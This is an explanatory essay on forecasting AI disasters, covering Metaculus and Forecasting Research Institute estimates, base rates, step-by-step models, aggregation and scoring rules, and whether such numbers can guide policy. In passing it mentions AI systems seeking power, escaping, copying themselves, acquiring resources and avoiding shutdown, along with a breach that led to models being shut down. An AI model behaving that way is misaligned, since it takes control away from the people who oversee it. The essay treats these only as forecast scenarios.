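A government deciding whether to pay for an expensive emergency measure needs at least a rough idea of how likely the emergency is. Most published probabilities of AI disasters come from surveys of experts or from forecasting platforms, where anyone can answer questions with fixed deadlines and rules. To estimate a probability, forecasters may count past disasters, extend a trend or break a disaster into steps. Many of their estimates also include an often unstated guess about how well institutions would respond.

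### What the questions cover

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into one community estimate. For the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, users estimate the chance that a malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In October 2025 the estimate was 80%. The estimate for a similar question with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion was 40%.

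The rules for settling a question can exclude much of what a government worries about. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post, the AI in both questions has to behave unexpectedly, so an attack that a person ordered does not count. A disaster that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system, does not count either. On a strict reading, the negligence rule could exclude a far more harmful version of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The $1 billion threshold is fairly low, since Delta alone put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at $500 million.

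The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

| Event | Estimate | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032 | 80% | 141 Metaculus users | October 2025 |
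| An AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032 | 40% | 41 Metaculus users | October 2025 |
| An AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | Panel's experts (median) | May–June 2026 |
| The same | 70% | Panel's superforecasters (median) | May–June 2026 |
| The same | 35% | Panel's members of the public | May–June 2026 |

Assuming the event happens, the panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying their 62% probability of the event by one quarter gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Metaculus users gave 40% over about the same period, even though their question requires a larger event and counts only malfunctions. The two groups disagree, and the 40% comes from only 41 people.

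Metaculus also has a "Ragnarök" series, which defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that such a catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to an AI failure. They gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more.

Both numbers assume that a catastrophe has happened, so neither is the chance of an AI catastrophe. The LessWrong post shows how to get that chance by multiplying. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave a 33% chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, which makes the chance of an AI catastrophe about 13%. With the newer figure of 25% for AI being the cause, it is about 8%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills nearly everyone is about 2.5%. In Metaculus'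 *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), the median forecast in December 2024 was June 2036, with a one-in-four chance of a date after 2051.

### Counting past disasters

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Base rates are hard to use for large AI failures because none has happened yet, so forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if an event happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the estimated chance of it happening next year is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no events in ten years, that is 1/12, or about 8%.

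Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every yearly rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This stops a forecaster from concluding that an event is impossible just because it has not happened yet. The rule gives a 48% chance of at least one event in the next ten years. This is lower than the 58% that a constant 8.3% chance each year would give, because under the rule each year without an event lowers the estimate for the next.

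The answer depends heavily on which past events and years the forecaster counts.

| What the forecaster counts | Years | Years with an event | Chance next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-caused failures in the past ten years | 10 | 0 | 1/12, or 8% |
| Large AI-caused failures since 1956, when AI became a research field | 70 | 0 | 1/72, or 1.4% |
| Large AI-caused failures since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 | 4 | 0 | 1/6, or 17% |
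| Software failures and attacks that cost billions, since 2017 | 10 | At least 2 | At least 3/12, or 25% |

The two events in the last row are NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, and the CrowdStrike outage. Neither involved an AI agent, so the row is relevant only if AI will fail in similar ways. The 70-year record is misleading because for most of that time no AI system was connected to anything important. The four-year record covers the most relevant systems but is so short that the answer comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption. Any one of these rows would be hard to defend against a forecaster who preferred another.

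Extinction is harder still because there are no past cases to count. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) compared AI with other threats that people have plausibly claimed could wipe out humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons. The probabilities for these threats ranged from zero to 0.056%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 0.0054%, about 15 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.00037%, which gives more influence to small numbers. Freitas-Groff also notes that superhuman AI may be qualitatively different from any intelligent species so far. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such estimates as a basis for government decisions, partly because AI lacks a good comparison.

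A base rate also includes the effect of past responses. If staff and customers have caught most dangerous faults early, the record will look safe, but it will stay safe only if they keep catching faults early.

### Extending a trend

When small events are common enough to count, forecasters can measure how fast they are growing. The FBI recorded $10.3 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, so losses roughly doubled in three years. At that rate, they would double twice more by 2031, to about $84 billion.

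The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected less than that. Their median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, although in the rapid case they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Those who predicted high losses argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and that old computer systems and human habits are slow to change. An expert who forecasts losses below the trend line is assuming that something, such as better defences, will slow their growth.

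The same method suggests that AI incidents will become much more common. Models fitted to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, project 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. Some of that growth would come from better reporting, and most of the incidents would be small.

To estimate how often disasters will happen from how often small incidents do, a forecaster has to assume how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. In an invented example, 100 incidents a year cause at least $1 million of damage, and each tenfold increase in damage makes incidents ten times rarer. There would then be one incident a year above $100 million and one every ten years above $1 billion. If the total number of incidents grew tenfold, a billion-dollar incident would happen about once a year.

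This approach assumes that a disaster is a larger version of a small incident. That may be reasonable for a faulty model, which could disrupt ten hospitals or a thousand, but it is less reasonable for an escaped model, which might cause no damage until it was able to cause a great deal.

Forecasters also extrapolate from trends in what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel revisited its estimates of when rapid progress might arrive. If rapid progress arrives sooner, a failure before any given date becomes more likely, and institutions have less time to prepare.

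### Splitting a disaster into steps

A forecaster who finds the whole question too hard can estimate the probability of each step that would lead to the disaster and multiply the results. In *Probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk* (2024), one member of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%. They put the chance that AI would kill a million people if superintelligence arrived at about 70%. Multiplying the two gives a 28% chance of both.

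*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in six steps. It gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
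| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

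Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. This method is useful because it lets critics see exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts the probabilities for the first four steps also accepts a 14% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The fifth step depends largely on whether people can regain control, so it is partly a forecast about institutions. Raising that step alone from 40% to 80% would double the final answer to about 10%, and lowering it to 20% would halve it.

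Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also mislead, because the result tends to be small, especially if the forecaster forgets that each step assumes the earlier ones. For instance, if AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage, they are probably quite capable, which makes them harder to stop than an average AI system. The product also covers only one route to disaster, so it leaves out any route that skips a step.

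### Asking "what if?"

Conditional questions show how much a future event should change a forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and tested some of them on eight superforecasters who were sceptical of the danger and eleven experts who were worried about it. The average extinction probability was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 17% among the experts.

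The forecasters estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to extinction if it happened. Dividing the second estimate by their original probability of extinction shows how much the event would change their forecast. A ratio of 1 means no change. The table shows the average ratio for three events involving institutions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
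| By 2050 AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and an expert panel then finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat | 23 | Not asked |
| By 2070 spending on computing for AI is high, making AI safe looks very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| By 2050 charitable giving collapses, corruption rises sharply or autocracy spreads | 1.0 | 0.9 |

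The superforecasters reacted more strongly to a failed response to an AI disaster than to any other event they considered. A general decline in institutions made almost no difference to either group. This suggests they cared about how institutions would handle AI in particular.

The figure of 23 is fragile, though, because only seven people answered and one strong opinion had a large effect on the result. The averages are also inconsistent with each other. The superforecasters gave the event a 6% chance, and multiplying their 0.25% chance of extinction by 23 gives about 5.8% if the event happens. Multiplying 6% by 5.8% gives a 0.35% chance of extinction through this route alone, which is more than their 0.25% for all routes combined. Averages across several people can conflict in this way even when each person's probabilities are consistent.

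Another answer shows how much a forecast can depend on a single unlikely event. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. If that happened, this person's extinction estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10%. That scenario therefore accounted for half of the original 0.1%.

Forecasters can also use conditional forecasts to state in advance how an event would change their estimates. One question asked how they would respond if developers had to disable an AI system that cost more than $5 million because it had hacked computers, copied itself or sought power in some other way. On average, superforecasters said this would multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2.4, and experts said 1.4. OpenAI's shutdown of the models behind the Hugging Face breach looks similar. If it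 meets the question's terms, both groups should already be more worried than they were in 2023.

### Combining many forecasts

A published probability usually combines many individual estimates, and the method of combining them can matter as much as the estimates themselves. The six Samotsvety forecasters gave probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% for an AI catastrophe. The average is 17.3% and the median is 13%. The group published 9.7%, which matches the geometric mean of the odds.

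To combine the six probabilities, a forecaster converts each one into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The forecaster then multiplies the six odds together and takes the sixth root, which here is about 0.108. Dividing this by 1.108 converts it back into a probability.

Very low forecasts have a large effect on the result of this method. If the person who said 1% had said 0.01%, the result would have fallen from 9.7% to 4.8%, while the ordinary average would have dropped only from 17.3% to 17.2% and the median would not have changed. Using odds makes sense if the person who says 0.01% has a good reason to be so confident, but less so if they just typed a very small number to mean "unlikely".

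Combining forecasts works best when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. But forecasters read each other's work, and one Samotsvety member cited three Metaculus estimates when explaining a forecast, so any error in those estimates could have carried over. Another member wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", and considered averaging the two numbers. Their geometric mean is 2%, which looks much more precise than the forecaster's actual opinion.

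Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts across all the questions they had put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the median forecast leaves out both the disagreement and the individual uncertainty.

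### How the response changes the forecast

The chance of a disaster depends on the response as well as the failure:

P(disaster) = P(failure) × P(not contained, given failure) × P(no recovery, given both)

Here, a failure is an event that could cause a disaster if nobody stopped it. Containment means stopping it before the damage becomes severe, and recovery means restoring essential services before the harm becomes lasting. The table gives the views of two invented forecasters.

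| | Optimist | Pessimist | Pessimist ÷ optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Not contained, given failure | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| No recovery, given both | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Disaster | 3% | 25% | 8.4 |

The pessimist's estimate is 8.4 times the optimist's. Their chances of failure differ by a factor of 2, and their two response terms together differ by a factor of 4.2. If the pessimist adopted only the optimist's view of AI, the estimate would fall from 25% to about 13%. Adopting only the optimist's view of institutions would lower it to 6%.

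These two forecasters could argue at length about how dangerous AI is without finding their main disagreement. They might make more progress by looking at how long it takes to detect an escaped model, or whether hospitals can work without their software. A government can also directly change the probabilities that depend on how institutions respond. If better preparation halved the chance that a failure goes uncontained, both forecasters' estimates of disaster would halve, even if neither changed their view of AI.

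However, the three terms are not independent. Faster AI progress could make failures more likely and also leave officials less time to learn how to contain them. The formula also assumes only one failure in the period. If there were several, institutions would have more chances to respond badly, but they could also learn from the earlier ones.

Most published forecasts give one number that combines how dangerous a fault would be with how well people would respond to it. For example, Metaculus gives an 80% chance of a malfunction that causes at least $1 billion of damage and a 40% chance of one that causes at least $200 billion. Dividing the second probability by the first suggests a 50% chance that a malfunction past the lower threshold also passes the higher one. The forecasts don't show how much of that 50% depends on whether people could stop the damage from growing.

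A few surveys ask forecasters for probabilities under different policy responses. In a 2025 study of biological risks by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, and fell to about 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove most of the extra risk from AI.

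MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also asked experts to compare current trends with a future in which governments and companies take practical precautions. On current trends, the 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, but also severe harm to democracy or privacy, so the result is not comparable with forecasts of deaths alone.

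### The reasons forecasters gave in 2022 and 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasters' written reasons along with their probabilities since its first large tournament, in the summer of 2022. Participants in that tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other global risks. They worked in teams, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%.

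Participants with low estimates doubted that an AI would want to kill so many people or could manage it, and some expected governments to restrict dangerous systems first. Those with high estimates thought that competition would push developers to take risks, and that a single uncontrolled system might be enough to cause that many deaths. Months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

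In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly, 11 of them sceptics and 11 concerned about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they discussed the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, so it included a judgement about recovery. The median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group, and neither group changed its estimate much.

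Much of their disagreement was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. The sceptics generally expected change to be slow enough for people to adapt. They also thought a prediction so far outside past experience needed very strong evidence. The concerned group thought building something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

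The participants also looked for questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The concerned group said that a series of smaller, escalating AI disasters would lower their estimate of an existential catastrophe, mainly because people would react to them. They considered a future without a clear warning the most dangerous. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study instead raised their estimates when asked about a disaster that killed a million people, but their question specified that the response had failed.

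### What the expert panel expects now

The institute's current panel is much larger and includes more than 300 experts from AI research, industry, economics and policy, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of the panel's written explanations and found that most of its forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting about superintelligence.

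In the 2026 survey, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a slow future, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
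| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters judged that rapid progress would make the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than 12 times as likely by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that the main reason was that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Others were less confident that such disasters would come in time or have that effect.

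For smaller disasters, the forecasters most often expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure or to enable cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Ordinary preparation, such as manual controls and quick software repairs, would make the most difference in the first two cases. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of such a disaster is therefore judging how well prepared power companies and hospitals are, as well as what AI might do.

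### Forecasts of what governments will do

The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI models now had dangerous abilities. They also cited the EU's power to restrict models, which was about to take effect. Those who expected a later one argued that governments would have less reason to act if companies held models back voluntarily. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom block its release.

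The June export order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but it did not settle the survey's question because the models were already public. It might not settle a question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative either, again because of the wording. In December 2025, RAND's forecasters gave an 11% chance that the United States would introduce new restrictions explicitly aimed at "frontier AI model development" by the end of July 2026. The June order was a new restriction, but it limited access to finished models, so a strict judge could decide that it does not count. An official who wants to know whether the government will act should read the exact wording of each question before relying on either number.

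In June 2026, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. But in Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 23 users gave a 75% chance that the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. Both forecasts could be right, since a law can pass without being strong enough.

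In McCaslin and colleagues' study, superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AI would cause a million deaths and that the response would be ineffective. The 75% can also be used to split this figure into its two parts. If a response would be ineffective 75% of the time, the chance of the deaths alone would be 8%, since 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different groups, but it suggests that the 6% is low mostly because the superforecasters doubted that AI would kill so many people, and only slightly because they thought governments might respond well.

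Foreign policy specialists are also pessimistic about institutions. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected 362 responses between April and June 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. More than 80% expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. But over 70% said that a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have little effect.

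If these specialists are right, institutions would handle the first serious accident badly and later ones somewhat better. A forecaster who agreed would use a high probability that containment fails in the first accident and a lower probability for later ones. The survey is little help in choosing the lower probability, because its questions were about whether countries would adopt common rules, and those rules could do little to contain an AI system.

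## How far can those probabilities be trusted?

Forecasters build a track record by answering many questions and comparing their answers with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance this year, another gives it 10%, and no disaster happens, their scores for that question are 0.0001 and 0.01.

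| Forecast | Score if there is no disaster | Score if there is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and a second puts it at 10%. If nothing happens, both score very well, and the tiny gap between their scores is almost no evidence about who was right. A disaster would favour the second forecaster by enough to outweigh 17 quiet years, but it might not happen for a long time. Even if the true chance is 10% a year, there is a 35% chance of ten quiet years in a row, and the first forecaster would have the better record throughout. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% yearly chance, which would take 50 years on average to arrive. People who said 0% would look better until it did.

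The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more severely, and gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who put 0% on an event that then happens. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. But *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) points out that no proper scoring rule can distinguish a correct forecast from one that is wrong only about the extremes. Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened doesn't help either, because it would favour people who always predict disaster. This problem is known as the *Forecaster's Dilemma*, after the title of a 2015 paper.

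### The track record on AI

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score because new results arrive every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers when the institute reviewed them in 2025. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

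| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they did not underestimate all new technology.

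Later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

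*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 259 earlier questions and found weak evidence that users had expected too much progress rather than too little. A government therefore can't correct today's forecasts just by assuming that AI will always arrive sooner than people say.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so identifying the best forecasters would not have settled whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists. Sempere notes that even groups chosen for their skill disagree, with Samotsvety expecting more dramatic change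 from AI than the superforecasters the institute recruited.

### Are forecasts about governments any better?

Forecasters can misjudge what AI can do and still be right about its effects on society. Todd found that most forecasters badly underestimated what AI models could do but correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far. If institutions also change slowly while AI improves quickly, a forecaster could be right about how a government will behave but wrong about how soon it will face an emergency.

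Few resolved questions test forecasts about governments directly, and most of those were easy. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) asked whether an AI safety bill would become law before October of that year. The final forecast of 1% earned a nearly perfect score, but Governor Newsom had vetoed the bill the day before the question closed, so the last forecasters already knew the answer. Another easy question was whether Congress would pass a bill regulating AI by the end of 2025. Users gave this a 2% chance around October of that year, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *Passing of the AI Act* (2021), and Congress passed no general AI law in that time.

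A bolder prediction did fairly well. The annual *State of AI* report predicted that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Within two months he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, according to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America*. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the order.

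Forecasters may also be too pessimistic about institutions. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, explains in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) that it publishes a second version of its experts' forecasts that corrects for pessimism. Experts who have learned to expect bad news from Washington might similarly underestimate how well officials would respond to an AI failure.

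None of these questions tests how well a government would handle a crisis. The Metaculus question on whether the response to a million deaths would be sufficient can be settled only after a million people have died. Forecasts of new laws have the same problem as forecasts of rare disasters. Someone who always predicts that Congress will do nothing will have an excellent record until a disaster changes the politics, which is when an accurate forecast would be most useful.

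### The case against using them in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against these numbers in 2024. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current technology.

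Another way to estimate a probability is to use a reliable model of the causes. Scientists can do this for asteroids. Thousands of small impacts indicate how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. But AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments react, and no accepted theory covers either.

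That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record, even one good enough to earn people's trust, could show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different sets of ordinary questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

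These enormous numbers depend on how the example is set up. The two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred, and even there by less than one percentage point, so chance differences between their two sets of questions obscure the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, and every question had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. It is therefore possible in principle to detect whether forecasters exaggerate small risks. In practice, it is hard to find a thousand questions with known answers about rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

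Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. Their more fundamental objection is that a government should be able to justify restricting what people can do, and a forecaster's estimate is a weak justification. They prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible.

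Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for extinction, the case they had in mind. It is weaker for a failure that costs a billion dollars, because faulty software has already done that much damage and engineers understand many of the causes. They support forecasting AI milestones because those forecasts can be scored, but some forecasts that were easy to score have since proved badly wrong.

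### Can governments do without them?

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials have to rely on probabilities, even if they don't state them. A government that refuses to pay for an emergency team is acting as if a crisis were too unlikely to justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in a reply to titotal that it is hard to choose a plan that works in many possible futures without at least a vague idea of how likely each one is.

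Officials need some estimate, but that doesn't mean the published ones are reliable. An unreliable estimate can be worse than an admitted guess if people mistake it for a measurement.

A Metaculus employee defended the numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. In one example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The contradiction was presumably an accident, but it supports using numbers, because nobody could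 have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Changes in a forecast can also be informative when its exact level is doubtful. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, chosen by a Metaculus employee. Users could also follow troop movements, which have no equivalent in AI.

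Conditional forecasts are another way to test forecasters sooner. Forecasters say how they would change their estimate of a disaster if a smaller event happened first. If that event happens, anyone can check whether they changed it as promised. This tests honesty and consistency more than accuracy, because the new estimate could still be wrong.

AI may make such forecasts much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a Metaculus tournament, by a margin that could easily have been chance. But officials deciding between policies need conditional forecasts most. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the tournament, and that experts still rated them below top superforecasters on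 such questions.

Rough ranges can still help set priorities. In the institute's 2026 survey, even the public's estimate of the chance that AI causes an event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was seven times the median expert's highest estimate for one that kills a tenth of humanity. Preparing for the smaller event first is reasonable even if both estimates are several times too high. But the estimates of sceptics and worried experts are too far apart to be used to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

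### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning may turn out to be false because people acted on it. Before 2000, companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that had prepared less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so people still disagree.

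A reassuring forecast can make a disaster more likely. For example, officials might hear that a disaster is unlikely because someone would surely stop it, and cancel the emergency team for that reason.

One remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with the preparation and one without it, but this can make a useful measure look harmful because governments prepare when they are worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency team halves the risk of disaster, from 10% to 5% in dangerous years and from 1% to 0.5% in calm ones. If governments create teams only in dangerous years, the risk will be 5% in years with a team and 1% in years without one. A forecaster who correctly predicted both figures would seem to have shown that teams cause disasters. To avoid this, forecasters have to estimate the risk with and without a team for the same year, but only one of those estimates can be scored,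 because the year either has a team or doesn't.

### The same number for different events

Two people can agree on a probability but disagree about what it describes. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which is narrower than the name suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

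Legal questions have similar problems. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI* asked about new laws before 2026. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images made with AI and published without consent. People could disagree about whether the act "substantively" regulates AI, since it could be seen as regulating only one use of it.

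Even careful researchers can misdescribe a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict how panel members would later judge the speed of AI progress, but presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares the problem to a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Those three sides suggest that the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Similarly, an expert who says that the chance of catastrophe is 25% could have plenty of evidence for and against it, or very little evidence,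 a quarter of which points to catastrophe.

### What to ask of a stated probability

A reader who comes across a probability of an AI disaster could ask:

- What exactly has to happen, by what date, and who decides whether it did?
- Does the number assume that people will prepare, and if so, how well?
- How strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and, separately, how strong is the evidence that it won't? These are the two questions that Lohn wants policymakers to add.
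- Has the forecaster been accurate on similar questions, including some about unlikely events?
- How wrong could the number be before it changed the decision?

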